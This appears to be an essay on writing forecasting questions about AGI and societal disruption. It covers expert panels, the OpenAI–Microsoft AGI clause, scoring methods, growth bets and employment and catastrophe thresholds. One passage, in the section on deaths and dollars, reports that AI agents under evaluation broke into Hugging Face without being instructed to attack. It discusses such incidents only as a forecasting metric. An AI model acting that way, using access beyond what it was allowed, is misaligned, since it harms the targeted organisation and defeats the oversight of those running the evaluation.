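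Repeated votes give the panel more chances to vote YES by accident. Suppose 45% of a large pool of experts believe that AGI exists, and an organiser polls 100 of them at random each year. Each poll has about a 13% chance of producing a YES majority, but five polls have about a 51% chance of producing at least one. A standing panel would fluctuate less because the same people answer each time, though its membership still changes. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% before the third. Requiring a majority in two consecutive polls would remove most accidental majorities.

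An invented panel question might read:

> This question resolves YES if, in two consecutive annual polls held before January 1, 2036, at least 10 of 15 judges vote that a publicly available AI system meets the definition below. Metaculus will draw the judges by lot from professors of computer science or economics who have no paid ties to an AI developer, and will draw replacements the same way if any leave. Before each poll, the judges may use the system for a month and will receive the results of independent tests. They vote in secret and may not forecast on this question. A later change of mind doesn't reverse the resolution. If Metaculus cannot hold the polls, it will annul the question.

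Barring people with paid ties to developers would exclude some of those who know the systems best, though they could still give evidence without voting. The ban on forecasting exists because a judge who had predicted YES would have a reason to vote YES. LEAP's members have this conflict, since they both forecast the panel's conclusion and help decide it, but one vote among several hundred rarely changes the result.

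### What Wave 8 asked about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth survey (Wave 8), which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

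The definition requires a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

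Fixing the standard at 2025 performance stops it from rising as professionals use AI to improve their own work. A system replacing someone who costs $40 an hour could cost at most $200 an hour, a much tighter limit than the 10,000-fold one in Parallel's Dictionary. The system doesn't need a robot body, but failing in a single office occupation would disqualify it.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

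The median date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel eventually agrees, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, rather than 50%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we spread the probability evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

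The date is also later than one might expect from the AI Impacts survey. In December 2024, the researchers in that survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, even though HLMI covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two surveys had different respondents and combined their answers differently, which might explain the whole gap. But the LEAP question is also about when a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system qualifies.

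A footnote to the institute's post describes AGI as the first commercial system to outperform "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This replaces the 90th percentile with the best human and leaves out the cost limit. A panelist who applies the footnote's definition could reject a system that meets both conditions in the main text.

Both versions of the first condition are hard to check. There are hundreds of non-physical occupations, each with many tasks, so a panelist would probably generalise from a few familiar jobs and whatever test results are available. That may be good enough if the system is far above or below the standard, but near the boundary the vote would depend heavily on which jobs the panelists know.

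The panel may also no longer exist when it is needed to settle the question. The institute has planned LEAP surveys through 2028, 22 years before the experts' median date. The average respondent to the first survey was 37 in 2025 and would be 112 in 2100. If the institute keeps the panel going, it can recruit replacements, but respondents then have to forecast the views of people who may not have been born yet.

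### What the 23% meant

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

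In the original white paper of November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario. A critic objected that the survey had asked respondents to predict a vote share, not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

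The difference matters because very different beliefs can produce the same answer. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so a forecaster does best by reporting the average share she expects. Here are three invented forecasters who should all report 23%:

| What she expects | Average share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of panelists will choose it, whatever happens | 23% | 0% |
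| A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, and otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| A 25% chance that 62% choose it, and otherwise 10% do | 23% | 25% |

The first forecaster is certain that the panel will split, while the second is certain that it will be unanimous but doesn't know which way it will decide. A government that wanted to know the risk of rapid progress would need to distinguish between these two forecasts, but it can't do so from the reported average.

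Even the last column can differ from the probability of rapid progress, because the panel can be wrong. If 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10% would choose it otherwise, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of (0.23 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 19%. If half would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and none would otherwise, the same 23% implies a probability of 46%.

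Some respondents may not have answered the question as written. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability instead of a vote share. If enough others did the same, the average mixes probabilities with vote shares, and no correction to the report can separate them.

A co-author of the report defended the approach, explaining that the institute wanted answers it could score. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but their votes can be counted. Asking about the panel also lets the institute reward an expert who would choose "rapid" regardless of the evidence but can still predict what his colleagues will choose. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but the share of votes a scenario receives is not the probability that it will happen. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the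 text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumes great progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as one from a major record label, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. The critic argued that calling such a world "slow" could lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The critic put the chance of AI gaining these abilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand.

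The author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered a world with less progress than the scenario described. Adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that people read the description very differently.

The critic was right that the wording could bias the answers, but we can't tell by how much without giving another group a version that includes a stagnation scenario. The one-in-a-thousand estimate now looks too low, at least for the software part. In May 2026 METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on longer tasks, but at a lower rate. METR's result doesn't cover the household robots.

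A better survey would ask each expert for her own probability of each scenario, and then for the probability that the panel will choose that scenario most often. Only the second answer can be scored, but readers could compare the two to see how much she trusts the panel.

### The panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later versions of this arrangement, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

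In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the previous year. OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, somebody would still have to judge a business forecast. Profit is also quite different from intelligence. A popular but limited chatbot could earn $100 billion over enough years, while a real AGI might earn much less if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

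On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

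The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what standard it would apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* (2025) criticised the lack of a clear definition, public criteria or independent oversight. A confidential agreement may have contained some of these details, but outsiders couldn't use them. To forecast the verdict, they would have had to guess the panel's membership, its definition of AGI and the evidence it would see.

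The panel could review a declaration only after OpenAI had made one, so it protected Microsoft from a false claim but could not reveal an AGI that OpenAI chose not to declare. If the payments were worth a hypothetical $5 billion a year, a verdict in 2027 instead of 2030 would save OpenAI $15 billion at Microsoft's expense. With that much at stake, both companies would fight over the choice of judges, and the loser would probably challenge the verdict in court.

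On February 27, 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved hadn't changed. Both changed under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27. The payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

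Willison infers from the new terms that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the panel, but the panel seems to have nothing left to decide. In the six months the arrangement lasted, there was no declaration of AGI for the panel to verify.

The companies had more reason than any forecaster to make an AGI panel work, but they replaced it with fixed dates and a cap. This one case is some evidence that panels are a poor basis for large payments, although the companies also had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers. A panel with less money at stake and published rules might be much easier to run.

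Forecasters who rely on someone else's panel also risk having it abolished before the question settles. Suppose a platform had opened a question in November 2025 on whether the panel would verify AGI by 2030. After the April amendment, the chance of a YES would have fallen to almost zero, even though the technology hadn't changed. The drafter could have avoided this by stating that the question would be annulled if the companies abolished the panel.

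### Scoring forecasts without an answer

Some questions have no observable answer, and others won't have one for decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters in such cases, including "intersubjective" measures, which compare people's answers with one another. Two well-known methods are reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 experts whether the best current AI system could do most office work if firms reorganised around it. No firm will run the experiment, so she can't check which answers are right.

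Under reciprocal scoring, she divides the experts into two groups of 50 and asks each person to predict the median probability that the other group will give. If that median is 30%, a prediction of 35% has a squared error of 0.0025 and a prediction of 60% has a squared error of 0.09. The idea is that people who can't communicate will use the evidence as their common reference point. An expert who expects the other group to think carefully and honestly should then predict a median close to her own best guess at the truth.

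The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each expert for a yes or no and for the share of the group that will say yes. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share giving the answer)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40 of the 100 experts say yes, but they had all predicted 25. Each yes earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each no earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, and here it is the same for everyone.

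This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than her colleagues do, so she should expect yes to be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that if everyone else answers honestly, her best strategy is to do the same. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

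Both methods have some experimental support. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers. Forecasters were about as accurate under it as under an ordinary proper score, and more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. In a 2012 survey of psychologists, those told that a truth serum would score their answers admitted to questionable research practices more often. This suggests they were more honest, although the researchers couldn't check what each person had done.

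Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose answers to factual questions, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority, so "no" is more common than the group predicted. Choosing the surprisingly common answer produced about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

Neither reciprocal scoring nor the truth serum corrects an error that the whole group shares. Suppose the right probability for the office-work question is 70%, but both groups rely on the same outdated study and give a median of 30%. Under reciprocal scoring, everyone who predicted 30% gets a perfect score. An expert who has found the mistake expects a lower score for reporting 70% unless she thinks the other group has found it too. The truth serum can reward an informed minority, as in the Harrisburg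 example, but it can't supply information that nobody in the group has.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters seem to share errors about AI. In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra on the revised version of the fourth and hardest tier. The superforecasters had generally expected slightly less progress than the experts, so comparing the two groups wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a late-2025 survey, also found that benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated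 AI progress.

A later panel vote is less vulnerable to shared mistakes than reciprocal scoring. LEAP's panelists will choose among the 2030 scenarios after seeing what happened, so they can correct a mistake they all made in 2025. With reciprocal scoring, both groups answer before the outcome is known, and they may agree only because they read the same things.

LEAP also includes questions that resolve within a year or two, partly to find out whether the forecasters who do well on them have different long-term views. Someone using the panel's 2050 date for AGI could check whether the most accurate short-term forecasters gave an earlier date. But people who correctly predict next year's benchmark scores may not be much better at predicting when a majority of experts will agree that AGI exists.

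## Criteria for large societal disruption

Forecasters can expect AGI without expecting it to transform the economy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. They gave less than a 3% chance that world output would grow by 15% in a single year by then. Forecasting societal disruption therefore requires a separate question, and its drafter has to choose which outcomes count as disruption.

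The table lists questions from the tournament and from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's questions on harm, cybercrime and government.

| What it counts | Question | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Tournament: world output in any year up to 2100 | Above 115% of the highest in any full prior year | Reported GDP |
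| Employment | LEAP: change in US white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs by 2028 and 2031 | None, forecasters give a percentage | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Deaths | Tournament: AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Deaths worldwide |
| Deaths or damage | LEAP: harm from a single AI-driven event by the end of 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Reports of the event |
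| Money lost | LEAP: US cybercrime losses in 2026, 2028 and 2031 | None, forecasters give a dollar figure | FBI |
| Political breakdown | LEAP: authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040 | None, forecasters give a count, now two | Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index |
| Historical importance | LEAP: AI's net impact on society by 2040 | Levels 5 to 10 on a scale of past technologies | Judgement |

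Each measure has gaps. LEAP's employment question counts jobs, so it would miss a firm that halved pay but kept all its staff. The number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies can change without any country changing how it is governed. The two now are China and Russia, and if Russia's economy slipped to eleventh place behind a democracy, the count would fall to one. The institute reads a rise to four as two of today's eight large democracies backsliding, which the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance if AI progress is rapid. That reading is reliable only if the drafter fixes the list of countries when the question opens.

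LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was the kind of event the question's drafters had in mind, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

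### Growth above the previous peak

World output usually grows by about 3% a year, and at 15% a year it would double in five years. The tournament's question required output to "exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". The invented figures below, with output in 2030 set at 100, show why the question compared output with the highest prior year and not simply with the previous year.

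| Scenario | 2031 | 2032 | Growth in 2032 | 2032 as a share of the previous peak | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump and rebound | 80 | 94 | 17.5% | 94% | NO |
| Boom | 104 | 121 | 16.3% | 116.3% | YES |
| Slump, then boom | 85 | 110 | 29.4% | 110% | NO |
| Steady fast growth | 110 | 121 | 10% | 110% | NO |

After the slump and rebound, the world is still poorer than it was in 2030, yet a rule based only on annual growth would resolve the question YES. Comparing output with its previous peak prevents this, but it also means that a genuine boom after a recession must make up the lost output before it counts. The rule also misses steady growth. At 10% a year, the world economy would grow 2.6-fold in a decade without the question ever resolving YES.

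GDP also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. A family that writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 lowers measured spending by $300, even though it has the will and keeps the money. Severe disruption can also happen without growth. If firms replaced a tenth of all office staff with software that did the same work, output would at first stay the same while millions of people lost their jobs.

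*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) applies the peak rule to the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from at least a year before.

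Quarterly figures show sudden jumps that annual averages smooth out. If output is flat until the end of 2030, grows by 4% a quarter through 2031 and then stops growing, output in the last quarter of 2031 is 17% above the previous peak, but average output rises by only 10% in 2031 and 6% in 2032. The question therefore resolves YES under the quarterly rule and NO under the annual rule.

Using output per person creates another problem, because it can rise when many people die. If a disaster killed a fifth of the population and reduced output by only 5%, output per person would rise by nearly 19%. The bettors did specify that only humans count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

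The name given to a threshold can also change the forecast. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as any scenario in which world output passes the 115% mark. In the same survey, it asked for the probability of passing that mark by 2100.

| Respondents | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Output above the 115% mark by 2100 |
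|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts | 16% | 10% |
| 23 specialists in AI | 15% | 5% |

These are Hadshar's medians. Both columns describe the same event, and the second allows 30 more years, so its medians should never be lower. At least some respondents must have used their own idea of "transformative AI" instead of the definition they were given. A drafter who wants a forecast of growth should leave out the label "transformative AI".

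### A threshold of 30%

Some bettors set a higher threshold. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan bets that world output, adjusted for inflation, won't exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to accelerate growth enormously, takes the other side. If output grew 30% a year, it would double in under three years. An earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders has the same output threshold but also pays Barnett if world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak.

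A 30% threshold leaves less doubt that something extraordinary has happened, but a question that uses it would resolve NO in some worlds that most people would call transformed. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes simulations with an economic model called GATE. Even with three complications added to slow growth, including the assumption that workers can't move to other tasks, the model predicts world growth of 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. World growth would then match the 20th-century peaks of East Asian economies but miss both the 15% and 30% thresholds.

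The phrase "130% of" is also easy to misread. To explain why he expects to win, Caplan asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to assemble building permits. Under the terms of his bet, output only has to rise by 30%. He may have been exaggerating, or he may have read the threshold as growth of 130%. The US bet's wording, "at least 15% higher than", avoids the confusion.

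Caplan's terms don't name a source for world output either. Economists can add up national economies at market exchange rates or adjust for differences in prices, which gives poorer countries more weight. If rich countries grow by 25% and the rest by 5%, world growth is 17% when rich countries make up 60% of the total and 13% when they make up 40%. A question with a 15% threshold could therefore resolve either way, depending on the method used.

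METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used world energy consumption, which doesn't depend on exchange rates, as a proxy for social transformation. It asked whether consumption would double or halve within a year. Doubling would indicate extremely rapid growth, and halving would indicate instability. This measure would miss a boom that came from using existing power more efficiently. METR also asked about disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The eight AI forecasting specialists gave median probabilities above 18% for all the extreme events, while the ten superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The groups were so small that the exact figures mean little.

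### Whether AI was the cause

None of these growth thresholds requires AI to be the cause. The US bet has "AI-Driven" in its title, but MacAskill's side would also win if the growth came from cheap fusion power. This hardly matters for the 15% and 30% thresholds, because few things other than AI could plausibly cause such fast growth.

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A question with a threshold as low as $40 billion would therefore reveal little about AI.

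Adding "caused by AI" to the question makes it more relevant but much harder to settle. The resolver has to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, and no statistical office publishes figures for the second. Most events also have several causes. For example, a dam might fail because a chatbot drafted a faulty maintenance schedule and a tired engineer approved it. The answer is YES if "caused by AI" means that the dam would have held without AI, but it could be NO if AI has to be the main cause.

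LEAP's respondents disagreed about how much of the risk of global catastrophe to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Forecasters who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they're right, almost any catastrophe will eventually count as "AI-related".

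### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Attributing changes in employment to AI is hard even with good data, as the case of young workers shows. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their "Canaries" study. They estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, which isn't the same as a loss of jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment in the exposed jobs had stayed flat while employment in the comparison group grew by 23%.

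Remote work could also explain the gap. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. A firm that went remote might therefore prefer to hire experienced people, even without AI. The 2025 version of the study found that the pattern largely remained when the economists excluded occupations suited to remote work. This is decent evidence against the remote-work explanation, though it depends on sorting occupations correctly.

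Murphy and colleagues also note that wages rose for the affected workers in the 2025 results. This could mean that fewer people wanted the jobs, not that employers wanted fewer people. But average pay would also rise if employers had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

The Stanford estimate can be true even though graduate unemployment has not spiked. Suppose a quarter of young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and the 19% gap consists entirely of lost jobs. Just under 5% of young graduates would then be affected. If three-quarters of them found other work or went back to university, graduate unemployment would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. The absence of a spike is therefore good evidence against a general collapse in graduate hiring, but weak evidence against a smaller effect in particular occupations.

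A resolver asked to settle three invented questions at the end of August 2026 would have to give three different rulings.

| Wording | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the latest Stanford estimate put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs at least 15% below that of their peers? | YES | The estimate is 19%, and the cause doesn't matter |
| Has AI reduced the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs by at least 15%? | Ambiguous, or NO if the criteria require proof | The gap may have other causes |
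| Is graduate unemployment at least three percentage points higher than a year ago? | NO | There has been no spike |

The question about what AI has done is the one most people care about, and the only one that the resolver can't settle by looking up a number. A drafter can improve it by replacing the cause with a named method:

> This question resolves YES if the last estimate that the Stanford team publishes before September 1, 2028 shows a gap of at least 15% after excluding occupations suited to remote work. The estimate must use the same age group, comparison group and measure of AI exposure as the August 2026 estimate. If the team publishes no such estimate after this question opens, Metaculus will annul the question.

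A YES resolution still wouldn't prove that AI caused the gap. Higher interest rates, for example, reduced hiring at technology firms around the time ChatGPT came out. But forecasters would at least know which rival explanation the resolver would rule out, and how.

### Late, revised and reworded figures

LEAP's employment question concerns the change in the number of jobs by January 1 of 2028 and 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its occupational figures for May of each year, and the criteria don't specify whether to use the figures for the May before or after each date. The bureau also builds each estimate from three years of employer surveys, so a sudden fall in jobs would appear only gradually in the figures.

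The choice of occupations also affects the totals. Six occupations represent all white-collar work, and software developers hold 37% of the jobs in that group. If developers lost a fifth of their jobs and nothing else changed, the white-collar total would fall by 7%. Among the service occupations, customer service representatives lost about 133,000 jobs between May 2023 and May 2024, but the service total still rose by 0.44%, mostly because of growth in nursing. Growth in other occupations could likewise hide job losses caused by AI in call centres.

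Statistical offices also revise their figures. The US growth bet settles as soon as any Bureau of Economic Analysis release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. These rules are sensible but slightly favour MacAskill, because an upward revision to an old quarter could win him the bet at any time before the bureau first publishes a figure for the end of 2033, while a downward revision couldn't undo a win.

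A change in a survey's wording can matter more than any revision. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only for marketing emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

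A forecasting question written before the survey's wording changed, such as "Will the Census Bureau report that at least 15% of US firms use AI?", would have resolved YES because of the new wording. The data don't show how to convert the threshold, which would become 27% if multiplied by 1.8 but 23% if raised by eight points. It's simpler to write the survey's exact wording into the criteria and annul the question if that wording changes. A drafter starting now should probably use the broader wording, since much of what firms do with AI happens outside production.

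### Deaths and dollars

Hadshar reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million people, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, it is doubtful that anything in recorded history would clearly qualify. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. If the deaths had been spread evenly over 20 years, only 5% would have died in any five-year period. A forecaster who thinks such a catastrophe unlikely may still expect something as bad as the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity.

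LEAP's version counts the share of people alive at the start of a five-year period who die by the end of it. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of humanity would die in five years anyway. Read literally, the criterion requires only a disaster that kills a little over another 6% of humanity. A drafter could count only deaths above the normal number, but the resolver would then need an estimate of how many people would have died without the disaster.

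LEAP's threshold for a smaller event is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which are very different amounts of harm. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million, less than a hundredth of the dollar threshold. A YES is therefore much more likely to come from deaths than from damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. These forecasts cover either outcome, so the chance of a $100 billion disaster could be much lower.

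Drafters who use a dollar threshold should specify whether it rises with inflation. At 2.5% annual inflation, $100 billion in 2050 would be worth about $55 billion in 2026 dollars. Drafters should also specify whether damage includes lost business and falling share prices, or only the cost of repairs.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would have fallen far below these thresholds. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were no reports of deaths or of damage close to $100 billion. The FBI's total could include the breach only if Hugging Face reported a financial loss, and one company's clean-up costs would be a tiny part of a $21 billion total. The breach would not have counted toward any of the other questions in the opening table either.

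That is a serious omission if the questions are supposed to give early warning. Attribution was also easier than usual, since OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. A question for such incidents could count confirmed break-ins by AI systems that nobody had instructed to attack the target, regardless of the damage. Damage thresholds of, for example, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion would also show whether incidents were getting worse long before one reached $100 billion.

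### When nobody is left to settle the question

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000, so the question would still resolve YES if a few people survived on a remote island. But those survivors would be unlikely to score anyone's forecasts, so forecasters would still have the incentive Parallel described to give the lowest possible estimate of the risk.

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts, instead of waiting for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this method but accepts that the information gains might be modest and help only with planning one to five years ahead.

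In the tournament, participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to forecast lower risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts. The best forecasters may have been less worried, but that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

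Another approach is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky has to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. He had a reason to accept because he can spend the money before the disaster he expects. But Caplan has to trust him to repay it, so this kind of bet is hard to copy on a platform with thousands of strangers.

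Forecasters can also answer questions about smaller disasters, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, that would leave people alive to settle the questions. Such questions test only part of a forecast about extinction, because the forecaster still has to judge how often such a disaster would kill nearly everyone. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the AI experts' forecasts imply 25%.

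The risk of extinction also affects the odds people will accept in bets on growth. Caplan and Barnett's bet is cancelled if either of them dies before it resolves, so the odds apply only to futures in which both survive. Someone who thinks AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction could therefore accept odds that imply a higher probability of explosive growth than their overall forecast.

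### Ranking AI among past technologies

LEAP also asks respondents for the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" will have reached various levels by the end of 2040, compared with past technologies. The levels come from the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver modelled on the scale for earthquakes. It is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the one below.

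The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The bottom row of the table is 100% minus the published figures.

| Level | Comparison | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
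| 7 or below | Credit cards (7), a leading brand of windshield wipers (5) | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

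An average of 8.06 suggests an impact like that of electricity, but averaging a logarithmic scale obscures how much of the expected impact comes from the highest level. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 11% for level 10 accounts for about 80% of the expected impact. The scale also doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, so forecasters who expect AI to eliminate disease could choose level 10, as could those who expect it to cause human extinction.

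The question avoids some of the problems with statistics, because respondents can include free services, lost jobs and political upheaval in one judgement. But whoever settles it must decide how much of the change AI caused, and there is no agreed way to weigh the different effects. Where data are unavailable, LEAP's general rule is to ask panelists for their best estimate on the resolution date.

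The date may also be too early for a fair comparison. The end of 2040 will be 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. In 1900, 18 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A panel voting then could easily have ranked electricity too low.

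## Writing joint and conditional questions about AGI and disruption

People who disagree about whether AGI will transform society can agree in advance on what will count as AGI and what will count as disruption, and then forecast the two events together. Otherwise, someone who expects a transformation can hold on to that belief through almost any outcome. If AI systems pass every test by 2030 and life in 2040 goes on much as before, she can say that they weren't real AGI. Someone who expects little change can say the same about the systems behind an upheaval.

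### Keeping the two criteria apart

The criterion for AGI must not include societal disruption. If it does, the answer to "If AGI arrives, will it disrupt society?" is YES by definition, and forecasters have nothing to disagree about. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on getting experts to spell out their beliefs, similarly rules out any condition whose measurement criteria overlap with the outcome's.

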